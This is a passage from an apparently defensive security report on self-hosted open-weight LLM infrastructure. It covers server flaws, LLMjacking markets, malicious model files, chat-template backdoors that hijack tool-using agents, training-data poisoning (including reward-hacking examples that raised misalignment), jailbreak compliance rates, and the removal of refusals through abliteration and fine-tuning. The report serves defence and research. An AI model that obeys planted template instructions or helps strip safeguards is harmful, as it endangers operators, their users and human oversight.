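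Sysdig put a vulnerable LMDeploy server online as a decoy. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub listed the flaw in its global database, compared with 36 hours for LiteLLM's database flaw later that week. LMDeploy's own repository had posted the notice almost three days before GitHub's listing, so anyone watching it had about three and a half days' warning before the attack. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to reach cloud credentials, two databases and an administrative function that could disrupt a model running across several machines.

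Nobody had published attack code at the time, but as with LiteLLM's flaw, an attacker could work from the advisory, which named the file and the missing check.

LMDeploy version 0.12.3 blocks internal addresses. For machines in Amazon's cloud, Sysdig recommends requiring the newer version of the metadata service, which responds only to requests with a session token. An attacker can't get a token through a flaw that only allows fetching a web address. Limiting the server's outgoing connections helps on any cloud. The same precautions make sense for a LiteLLM gateway, because it also downloads images for callers.

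Attackers have tried request forgery on Ollama through the function that downloads models. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign from October 2025 to January 2026 that used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and made 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers, thought the people behind it were probably researchers or bug hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reports that the firm's decoys recorded further attempts over three weeks that spring. Operators can block these attempts by letting the server download only from registries they trust.

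Several vLLM flaws were worse because they could let an attacker run programs on the server. One of them, CVE-2025-32444, affected operators who used Mooncake, an optional component that lets several machines share the work of one model. The machines exchanged data over connections with no login, using pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

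CVE-2025-62164 involved prompts that callers submit as ready-made numerical data. Malformed data could corrupt the server's memory, crashing it and possibly letting the attacker run code. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw. CVE-2026-22778, from early 2026, combined an error message that revealed where data sat in memory with a bug in a video decoder, so an attacker could use a malicious video to take over the server. It affected servers that accepted video, and version 0.14.1 fixed it.

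SentinelLABS warns that a single new flaw could affect a large share of exposed servers at once, because they run so few kinds of model. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families by every measure it used, and 48% of hosts had models in the same compressed format. The memory leak in Ollama was close to this kind of flaw, since it was in the code that loads GGUF files.

### How thieves find, test and resell access

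Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, when thieves mostly used stolen model access themselves or supplied a small circle. Wiz's *LLMjacking for roleplaying campaign* describes about 75,000 successful model calls over 48 hours in August 2024, apparently for a role-play site. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) traces how the practice became a market in which buyers need no technical skill.

Pillar Security documented one such business using decoys that captured 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) divides the work into three parts. Automated scanners list exposed servers. Other machines then test each server by trying common placeholder keys, checking which models it offers and assessing the quality of the answers. Finally, a marketplace that advertises itself as a unified gateway to more than 30 model providers sells access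 at 40% to 60% below the normal price and takes payment by PayPal or cryptocurrency.

On average, the checks came two to eight hours after public scans. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the sellers either follow public indexes such as Shodan or run their own scanners. Shared infrastructure is good evidence that the checks are linked to the marketplace, but the scanners could belong to somebody else.

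GreyNoise recorded what may be part of the same operation. Of the 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October and January, 80,469 came from two IP addresses within eleven days. The requests from those addresses were for models from every major developer, and most contained harmless questions such as how many states the United States has.

An ordinary Ollama server can't run Claude or Gemini, so the visitors were probably looking for misconfigured gateways that would pass the question to a paid model. One of the two addresses is in the block that Cohen and Fogel tie to the marketplace. This suggests a connection, but many customers of a hosting company can share one block.

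**Stolen keys.** Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises a November report by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. One group collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. More often, the thieves started with a stolen cloud credential. One intruder got in through a LiteLLM gateway and turned ordinary keys into administrator credentials using the guardrail flaw CVE-2026-40217, which Obsidian had already demonstrated in the laboratory.

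The thieves behind October's malicious LiteLLM release took about four and a half hours to start testing stolen Amazon credentials. According to Help Net Security, the credentials came from build machines and Kubernetes nodes, and the thieves hoped to reach models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Wiz, which observed the activity, links it to LLMjacking. A company that learned of the theft in the afternoon and waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late to prevent the testing.

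Companies that don't use AI services can also be victims. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company had its cloud's AI services switched off, and the intruders turned them on. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and got around rate limits by constantly creating and deleting service accounts. The thief also watched the victims' billing pages to see how much the theft was costing them.

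Another intruder built an AI system in a company's Google Cloud account, at the company's expense. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, citing a Google report of September 2026, describes how the intruder got in with a leaked GitHub token and installed LiteLLM, leaving it open to the internet. The intruder then requested a higher GPU quota and ran a model over the company's own data.

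Google calls resellers of stolen access "LLM Mixers". They run gateways that pool many victims' keys behind one address and meter each subscriber's use. One of them, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, which probably happened when victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys.

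Other sellers charge even less. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports discounts of up to 97% and sellers who replace an account for free if the provider blocks it. Yet the average price of AI accounts on the criminal forums Google monitors more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia. Demand may have grown faster than supply, and even a doubled price can be far below the legitimate one.

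Most people scanning for AI servers may have nothing to do with the trade in stolen access. CyberDesserts ran a decoy for 72 hours in May 2026 and saw mainly commercial or research scanners. One group of seven addresses sent 75.7% of the traffic. The clearly malicious visitors looked for passwords and cloud keys, and none tried to exploit the AI software.

A decoy that is online for three days can easily miss rarer visitors, though. One scanner arrived after about two days and sent test prompts roughly every 45 minutes until the decoy closed. Its first requests included a check for LiteLLM.

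### What the theft costs

A thief who uses stolen access to send five requests a second and gets 2,000-token answers would generate 864 million tokens a day (5 × 2,000 × 86,400 seconds). At $10 per million tokens, the victim would pay $8,640 a day, or about $259,000 in a 30-day month. At the 87% discount that Capgemini's survey found for open-weight models, the same use would cost about $1,120 a day.

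The worst cases are far higher. Google and Mandiant report charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At $10 per million tokens and 2,000 tokens per answer, a thief would need to send about 58 requests a second to run up $100,000 in a day.

A thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second at almost $2 each. At $10 per million tokens, $2 buys 200,000 tokens, so the calls probably had long inputs. A coding agent, for example, resends files and the earlier conversation with each call. The subscribers may also have chosen more expensive models.

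At that rate the bill grows by about $125,000 an hour, so it would pass a $20,000 monthly limit in about ten minutes and reach $100,000 in about 48. TechRadar's "six digits in six minutes" looks exaggerated, since it would require a theft eight times as fast.

Thefts that run up smaller bills may be more common than the reported ones, since many victims discover a theft from an enormous bill. In early 2025, Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* described a resale service that could spread its customers' use across 55 stolen DeepSeek keys. If a service divided the $8,640 in the example evenly among 55 victims, each would be charged $157 a day, which a large company could easily mistake for a busy team's usage. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that attackers who don't automate heavy use "might fly under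 the radar".

Stolen access to a self-hosted model uses up the operator's electricity and processor time, much like the cryptocurrency mining that Microsoft found on a hijacked gateway. If the operator rents processors and the server automatically adds more as demand grows, the bill can become large.

### Whom the provider sees

A provider identifies its customers by their keys, so calls made with a stolen key appear under the victim's name, payment details and history. The provider treats them as the customer's ordinary use and charges the customer for them, as Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains. Someone who buys stolen access therefore never has to pass the provider's checks on who may open an account, and a company that passed them honestly can lose its access over requests it never made.

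Pooling makes it harder to trace the buyer. Suspicious requests on one account may come from dozens of subscribers. One subscriber's requests may also be spread over so many accounts that no single account has enough of them to show a pattern. Pooling also lets buyers get around restrictions by country. Dark Reading found people in Russia, Iran and China using such services to avoid bans on ChatGPT.

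Some controls still work when a key is stolen. The model runs on the provider's machines, so its trained refusals and the provider's filters still apply to a thief. The provider can also compare an account's use with its history and question a sudden change of country or model. It can also act against the key instead of the customer. According to Wiz, after the role-play campaign of 2024 Amazon changed the restrictions it places on keys it knows are compromised so that they block Bedrock. The block works without anyone identifying the thief, but only for keys that Amazon has recognised as stolen.

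On an open self-hosted server, no provider sees the requests, and the operator sees them only if someone has set up logging and reads the logs. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training, and it could count only those whose instructions were visible from outside. Servers on home networks are also useful to criminals because websites tend to trust home IP addresses and may mistake an attacker's traffic for an ordinary visitor's.

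Attackers have begun to use this free capacity. In June 2026 Sysdig described an automated attack tool that ran on an open Ollama model. Morin told IT Brew that the tool was still in testing and that Sysdig had not seen anyone use it against a third party. According to LB.ua, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, has described intruders who install their own models on companies' cloud servers. He said one case involved a Chinese espionage group.

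Most open servers are of limited use to a skilled attacker. In Censys's September 2025 scan, 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, and SentinelLABS found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size. Such models can write spam and phishing messages in bulk, but they are far weaker than the models available through a stolen provider key. That probably explains why criminals pay for stolen keys when they could use tens of thousands of open servers for free.

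## What a downloaded model file can hide

An inference server that is closed to strangers is still at risk from the model files it loads. Operators commonly download these from Hugging Face, where anyone can post a model. Some files can run malicious code on the computer that loads them, much as the malicious LiteLLM releases did. Others leave the computer unharmed but contain a model that misbehaves, for example by writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Operators can prevent most attacks on the computer by choosing a safe format and checking a few small files, but nobody has a reliable test for a hidden fault in a model's behaviour.

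### Weights that run code on loading

Many models come in pickle, the Python format that was also involved in one of the vLLM flaws. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. Some instructions import a function and call it. Legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run system commands during loading, before anyone has sent the model a request.

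Safer formats have not replaced pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. The repositories that offered only pickle models together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

The two common defences are scanners and restricted loaders. Scanners search a file for functions known to be dangerous, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the scanners' lists, and the other called a listed function indirectly. Restricted loaders allow only approved functions. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has used one by default since November 2024. The restricted loader is much safer, but it rejected at least one model in 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories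 (15.4%), and some libraries switch it off to keep their own models working.

The researchers' own tool analyses a library's code to work out which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An operator would still need another way to load the remaining fifth.

In 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, found malicious models on Hugging Face in which attackers had used a new technique to hide code in pickle files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository presented as a Qwen2 language model. It contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. The repository stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Checking the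 file's size would have shown that it was too small to be a language model. By May 2026, The Next Web (2026) was reporting hundreds of malicious models on the site.

### What safetensors prevents and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file stores a model's weights but no instructions to call functions, so an operator who accepts only this format avoids pickle attacks. The operator has to set the loading software to reject pickle files, because publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

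The safetensors format covers only the weights. Some models also need Python code from the same repository, which the loading library runs if the user allows it. Other repositories ask users to run a script themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and had a nearly identical description. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because the repository's instructions told users to run a script. The script showed fake training output while it downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines.

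The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. So a high download count is poor evidence that a model is safe. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account.

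A file without any code can also exploit a bug in the program that reads it, as the GGUF files that triggered Ollama's memory leak did. Operators need to keep the inference server up to date whichever file format they choose.

### Chat templates

GGUF files, which Ollama and llama.cpp use, contain both the model's weights and a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation in the layout the model learned in training. The server runs this template on every request. An attacker can change the template and redistribute the file without altering the weights.

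*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes chat templates that add a hidden instruction to the prompt when the user's message contains a chosen phrase. The researchers tested 18 models on four inference programs. When the phrase appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, the models performed as well as before.

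The researchers also tested agents that could use tools. In one benchmark, the hidden instruction took control of agents running GPT-OSS-20B in 69% of cases and Mistral-8B in 61%, compared with less than 1% without the phrase. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 19%, which the researchers attributed to technical problems in its reasoning format, since the model did not explicitly refuse.

The benchmarks' defences against prompt injection did not stop the attack, because they look for malicious text in what users and tools send, and the template puts its instruction where the operator's own instructions normally go. Models that followed instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit. Hugging Face's scans raised no warning about the altered files.

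Developers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF versions that most people run. An operator who trusts Alibaba or Google may therefore download a file, including its template, from a stranger.

Attackers used the method in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control, placed after the end of the model data, where inference programs do not read. On 26 November the attacker changed the template so that every answer began with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The templates in the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

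The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but the trojan ran only if a person or an agent carried out the command that launched it, so calling everyone who downloaded a model a "victim" overstates what the scan found. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template that launches it.

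The five repositories are a tiny fraction of the 226,310 GGUF repositories that the scan included, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). This is consistent with the hundreds that The Next Web reported if, as seems likely, Düzgün was looking only for tricks specific to GGUF.

Using safetensors would have stopped the attacker from appending a trojan to the weights, but not from altering the template. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* cites a warning from Spectrum Security that safetensors models keep their templates in a separate file, which an attacker can poison in the same way.

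### Trusted names that change owners

Programs usually fetch a Hugging Face model by its account name followed by its model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that an attacker could then post a malicious model under the old name and wait for other people's software to download it. Both work at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

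The danger is hardest to notice after a company has moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so downloads keep working. But if the company deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger uploads under the old model's name takes precedence over the redirect.

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. To test each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing attack code, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. Since their report in February 2025, Google has checked daily for abandoned models and blocked their deployment.

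Operators can avoid the problem by requesting an exact revision of a repository, identified by a long code that a new owner can't reproduce at will. If that revision no longer exists, the request should fail instead of returning a stranger's file. A private copy also protects against deletion. Either step would have kept the template changes of 26 November from reaching people who had downloaded the model earlier.

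### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and scores normally on tests. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that link the trigger to the unwanted behaviour. This puts no malicious code in the model file, so a malware scanner won't detect it.

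Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

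The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Attackers can plausibly get 250 documents onto the public web, where developers collect much of their training data.

The team got a similar result with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

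Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive developers' later safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

Adding clean training data can also bring out a hidden behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from such data if both started as the same model. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written by the normal model for other users, the second copy answered in German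 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

They explain this by the fact that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training can link German to either one, and it links it more readily to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

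L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and about 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula, but the formula does show how clean data can have such a large effect.

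A more worrying experiment used examples of a model cheating on simple tasks, each with a system prompt that asked it to satisfy the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When cheating examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

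This matters to operators who fine-tune models on outside data. A company may test a purchased dataset by training on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with its own examples of the same task. Mixing in unrelated clean data had much less effect. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero.

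Most of these experiments used small models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that model would take up about 26 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 takes up 60 times as much. The number of poisoned documents needed did not grow with model size, which suggests that size alone would not protect a larger model, but nobody has shown this at the scale of the best open-weight models.

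None of the attacks on Hugging Face users described above relied on a backdoor in the weights. Editing a template or adding a script is much easier than poisoning a model's training, so most attackers have little reason to attempt the poisoning, though a government or a well-funded criminal group might have a reason to.

### What verification can show

A checksum is a value computed from a file's contents that can be used to identify copies of the file. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by 29 November, but that a model on Ollama's site had the same checksum as one of the malicious files. KIberblick found the match in the published listing, without downloading the model.

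| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum matches the published one | The file is the one published | A publisher who is malicious, or whose account an attacker controls |
| Valid signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Anything wrong before signing |
| Malware scan finds nothing | No known attack code | New methods, templates and backdoors |
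| Template matches the developer's | Nobody has altered the template | Changes to the weights |
| Model passes behaviour tests | It behaved well on those inputs | A trigger that the tests did not include |

A compressed model is a different file from the original, so its checksum will never match the developer's. According to Fogel and colleagues, GGUF files also circulate without signatures. An operator can solve both problems by downloading the developer's original weights, checking them and compressing them in-house. Comparing the template is quick, but companies that customise their templates will have to review the differences by hand.

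No existing test can prove that a model has no backdoor. A trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of a trillion phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 32 years. Researchers have more efficient ways to search, but these can still miss a trigger.

The gateway can also hide differences between models from applications, because a model's name in LiteLLM is only a label that the operator chose. Two servers behind the same name may run different compressed versions, or one may run a fine-tuned model. For each deployment, the operator should record the source repository and exact revision, the checksum, the compression level, the template, and any fine-tuning, including the data used. After a discovery like the one in November, the operator can then search these records to find out within minutes whether any server runs a malicious file. Customers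 of a provider that hosts an open-weight model normally cannot compute a checksum, so they have to trust the provider's account of what it runs.

### Do Chinese models carry extra risk?

Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models, so many operators have to decide whether to trust them. Much of the official evidence comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models.

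The hijacking result matters more to an operator because outsiders can exploit that weakness through prompt injection. Weak refusals mostly endanger other people, since the operator's own staff would have to make the harmful requests.

The 2026 results are less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI and AISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

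These hacking scores measure what a model can do to other people's systems, so they don't tell an operator whether the model is safe to run. Estimates of the gap between open and leading models also differ. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. That is twice the average lag Epoch AI measured for open models in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests, based on Irregular's own tests, that the gap may be shrinking on some long hacking tasks.

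An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, proposes that the US government and American developers write common tests for jailbreaks, agent hijacking and backdoors that a model from any country could pass. It adds that, on current evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. That is plausible for jailbreaks and hijacking, where the 2025 differences were large, though "mixed" results for GLM-5.2 make it less certain. The claim goes too far for backdoors, because no test can yet show that any model, American or Chinese, is free of them.

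None of these evaluations reports a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, but this is weak reassurance because backdoors are hard to find. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, which is a reasonable cause for caution but not evidence about any particular file. Self-hosting at least keeps the operator's prompts away from the developer. The better-supported concern is that an agent using one of these models may be easier to hijack. Operators can test for this before giving a model from any country access to tools or internal documents.

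## Safeguards built into open weights and how long they last

Developers of open-weight models have to consider what strangers will do with their models, and the only safeguards that come with the weights are those built into the model. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or add training meant to make tampering difficult. Refusals are easy to remove, while gaps in a model's knowledge of biology have lasted much longer in tests. Developers have had less success removing hacking skill.

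### Refusals and their removal

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned from a huge amount of text, and this later training does not erase that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a wrapper around abilities that remain underneath.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it again or by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, which hobbyists call abliteration. Neither method needs much equipment. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including one with 70 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor for less than $200.

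Many people now publish altered models. *Gemma 4 E4B*, by a pseudonymous Hugging Face tester called DreamFast, compares 23 altered versions of a small Google model with the original. DreamFast sent each model 400 harmful requests from a standard test and had another AI model judge the answers. Someone had tried to edit out the refusals in 19 of the versions. The table shows the original and three of those 19.

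| Version | Harmful requests answered | School maths | Following instructions | Hard knowledge questions | Resisting common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's original | 30.8% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| The version that never refused | 100% | 87.1% | 81.5% | 43.5% | 31.6% |
| A version that refused three requests | 99.3% | 88.3% | 83.9% | 44.1% | 35.0% |
| The most downloaded version | 72.0% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 28.2% |

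The original model's overall compliance rate of 30.8% makes it look less strict than it is, because it complied with all 100 requests for copyrighted text. It answered only 23 of the other 300 requests (7.7%). The version that never refused answered all 300 and did as well at maths as the original, but it followed instructions less reliably and repeated misconceptions more often.

Small differences in these scores mean little, since two altered versions with identical weights answered 99.3% and 98.5% of the harmful requests. The large differences are real, though, and removing the safeguards can damage a model. Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. The most downloaded version lost 21 points in maths and sometimes produced no answer, yet it had 796,331 downloads, more than 14 times as many as the next most popular version.

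Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. Four of the 23 versions had changes that did not target refusals. One of these was trained further on 2,300 examples of another model's reasoning, presumably to improve its own. It answered 61 of the 300 requests that did not involve copyright, while the original model answered 23. An operator who fine-tunes a model on company documents should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

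These results are poor evidence of how much harm the answers could do. The judge decided whether a model complied, and a model with about 4.5 billion parameters can answer a question about dangerous chemistry and get the chemistry wrong. Removing refusals from a much more capable model matters more because its answers are more likely to be correct.

### Refusal-free models behind a gateway

Customers no longer have to alter a model or run one themselves to avoid refusals. On 26 October 2026, LiteLLM announced support for models without refusals from a provider called Abliteration. LiteLLM's *Abliteration* page lists four, at $1 to $3 per million input tokens and $2 to $5 per million output tokens. Once the gateway's operator adds a provider key and a few lines of settings, applications can call these models in the same format as any other.

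The operator chooses the model name that applications see, so staff may not notice that the model behind it no longer refuses harmful requests, especially if that model serves only as a fallback. The operator would need a filter outside the model to replace those refusals.

Some customers have good reasons to want such a model. For example, ordinary models may refuse requests from a security team that analyses malware. A criminal who wants to leave no record would do better with a private copy, because the provider can see requests and close accounts.

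Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the altered weights or sells access to them, other people can use the altered model without the skill to make it themselves. A safeguard can therefore fail even if it stops 99% of people from altering the model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 several groups tried to make safeguards that would withstand an attacker who has the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model until the simulated attack stops working. Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects while leaving its processing of ordinary text unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues modestly improved such defences by disturbing the model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and then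 training against it.

Other researchers soon broke these defences. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of text. In tests by two other groups, TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

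Circuit breaking had done best in an earlier comparison of tamper resistance, but when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge quickly came back. A company could undo this safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

Resistance that lasts only a few hundred fine-tuning steps gives little protection. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 10,000 steps in 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about six seconds a step, so 300 steps would take half an hour. They point out that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

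### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The 2024 methods all tried to suppress knowledge that the model already had, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to stop a model from learning it in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, using all the data for one and filtered versions for others.

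The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list the researchers had drawn from biology papers with possible relevance to weapons. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about one in twelve overall. For the final stage of training, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

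To measure the result safely, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons research but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

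The researchers then attacked the filtered models and models protected by circuit breaking.

| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the model 16 example questions with answers | Leaks some knowledge | Resists better |
| Fine-tunes it on ordinary articles | Scores do not change | Knowledge returns quickly |
| Fine-tunes it on specialist biology for about 10,000 steps | Scores stay low | Knowledge returns far sooner |
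| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Mostly fails to use the passage |
| Fine-tunes it and also supplies the passage | Answers well | Answers well |

Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the earlier defences. The fine-tuning used about 305 million tokens of specialist text, more than any comparable study had tried. The computing still cost only about $100, for two processors running for 17 hours at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

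The text was more expensive, because it came from a research dataset that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder for an attacker to collect, though nobody has measured how good the text has to be. Filtering therefore adds little to what an attacker spends on processors, but it makes the attacker find expertise and data, which is a better barrier because money alone doesn't produce a good dataset quickly.

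Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and gave the models the summary along with the question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

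The paper notes that a model adds little if a person could find the same text with a search tool. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is weaker for an agent that can read fifty papers overnight and work out how their methods fit together, which is closer to how people use models now.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, hypothesizing that false beliefs would be harder to overwrite than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This training often raised the model's score on the dangerous-biology test. They suspect that the made-up documents familiarized the model with the relevant vocabulary, which helped it guess.

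None of these models came close to the best open-weight models of their day, and the researchers trained them only until they reached 50% on the original test. Whether filtering holds up as well in a model hundreds of times larger is an open question, because a larger model may be better at reconstructing the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

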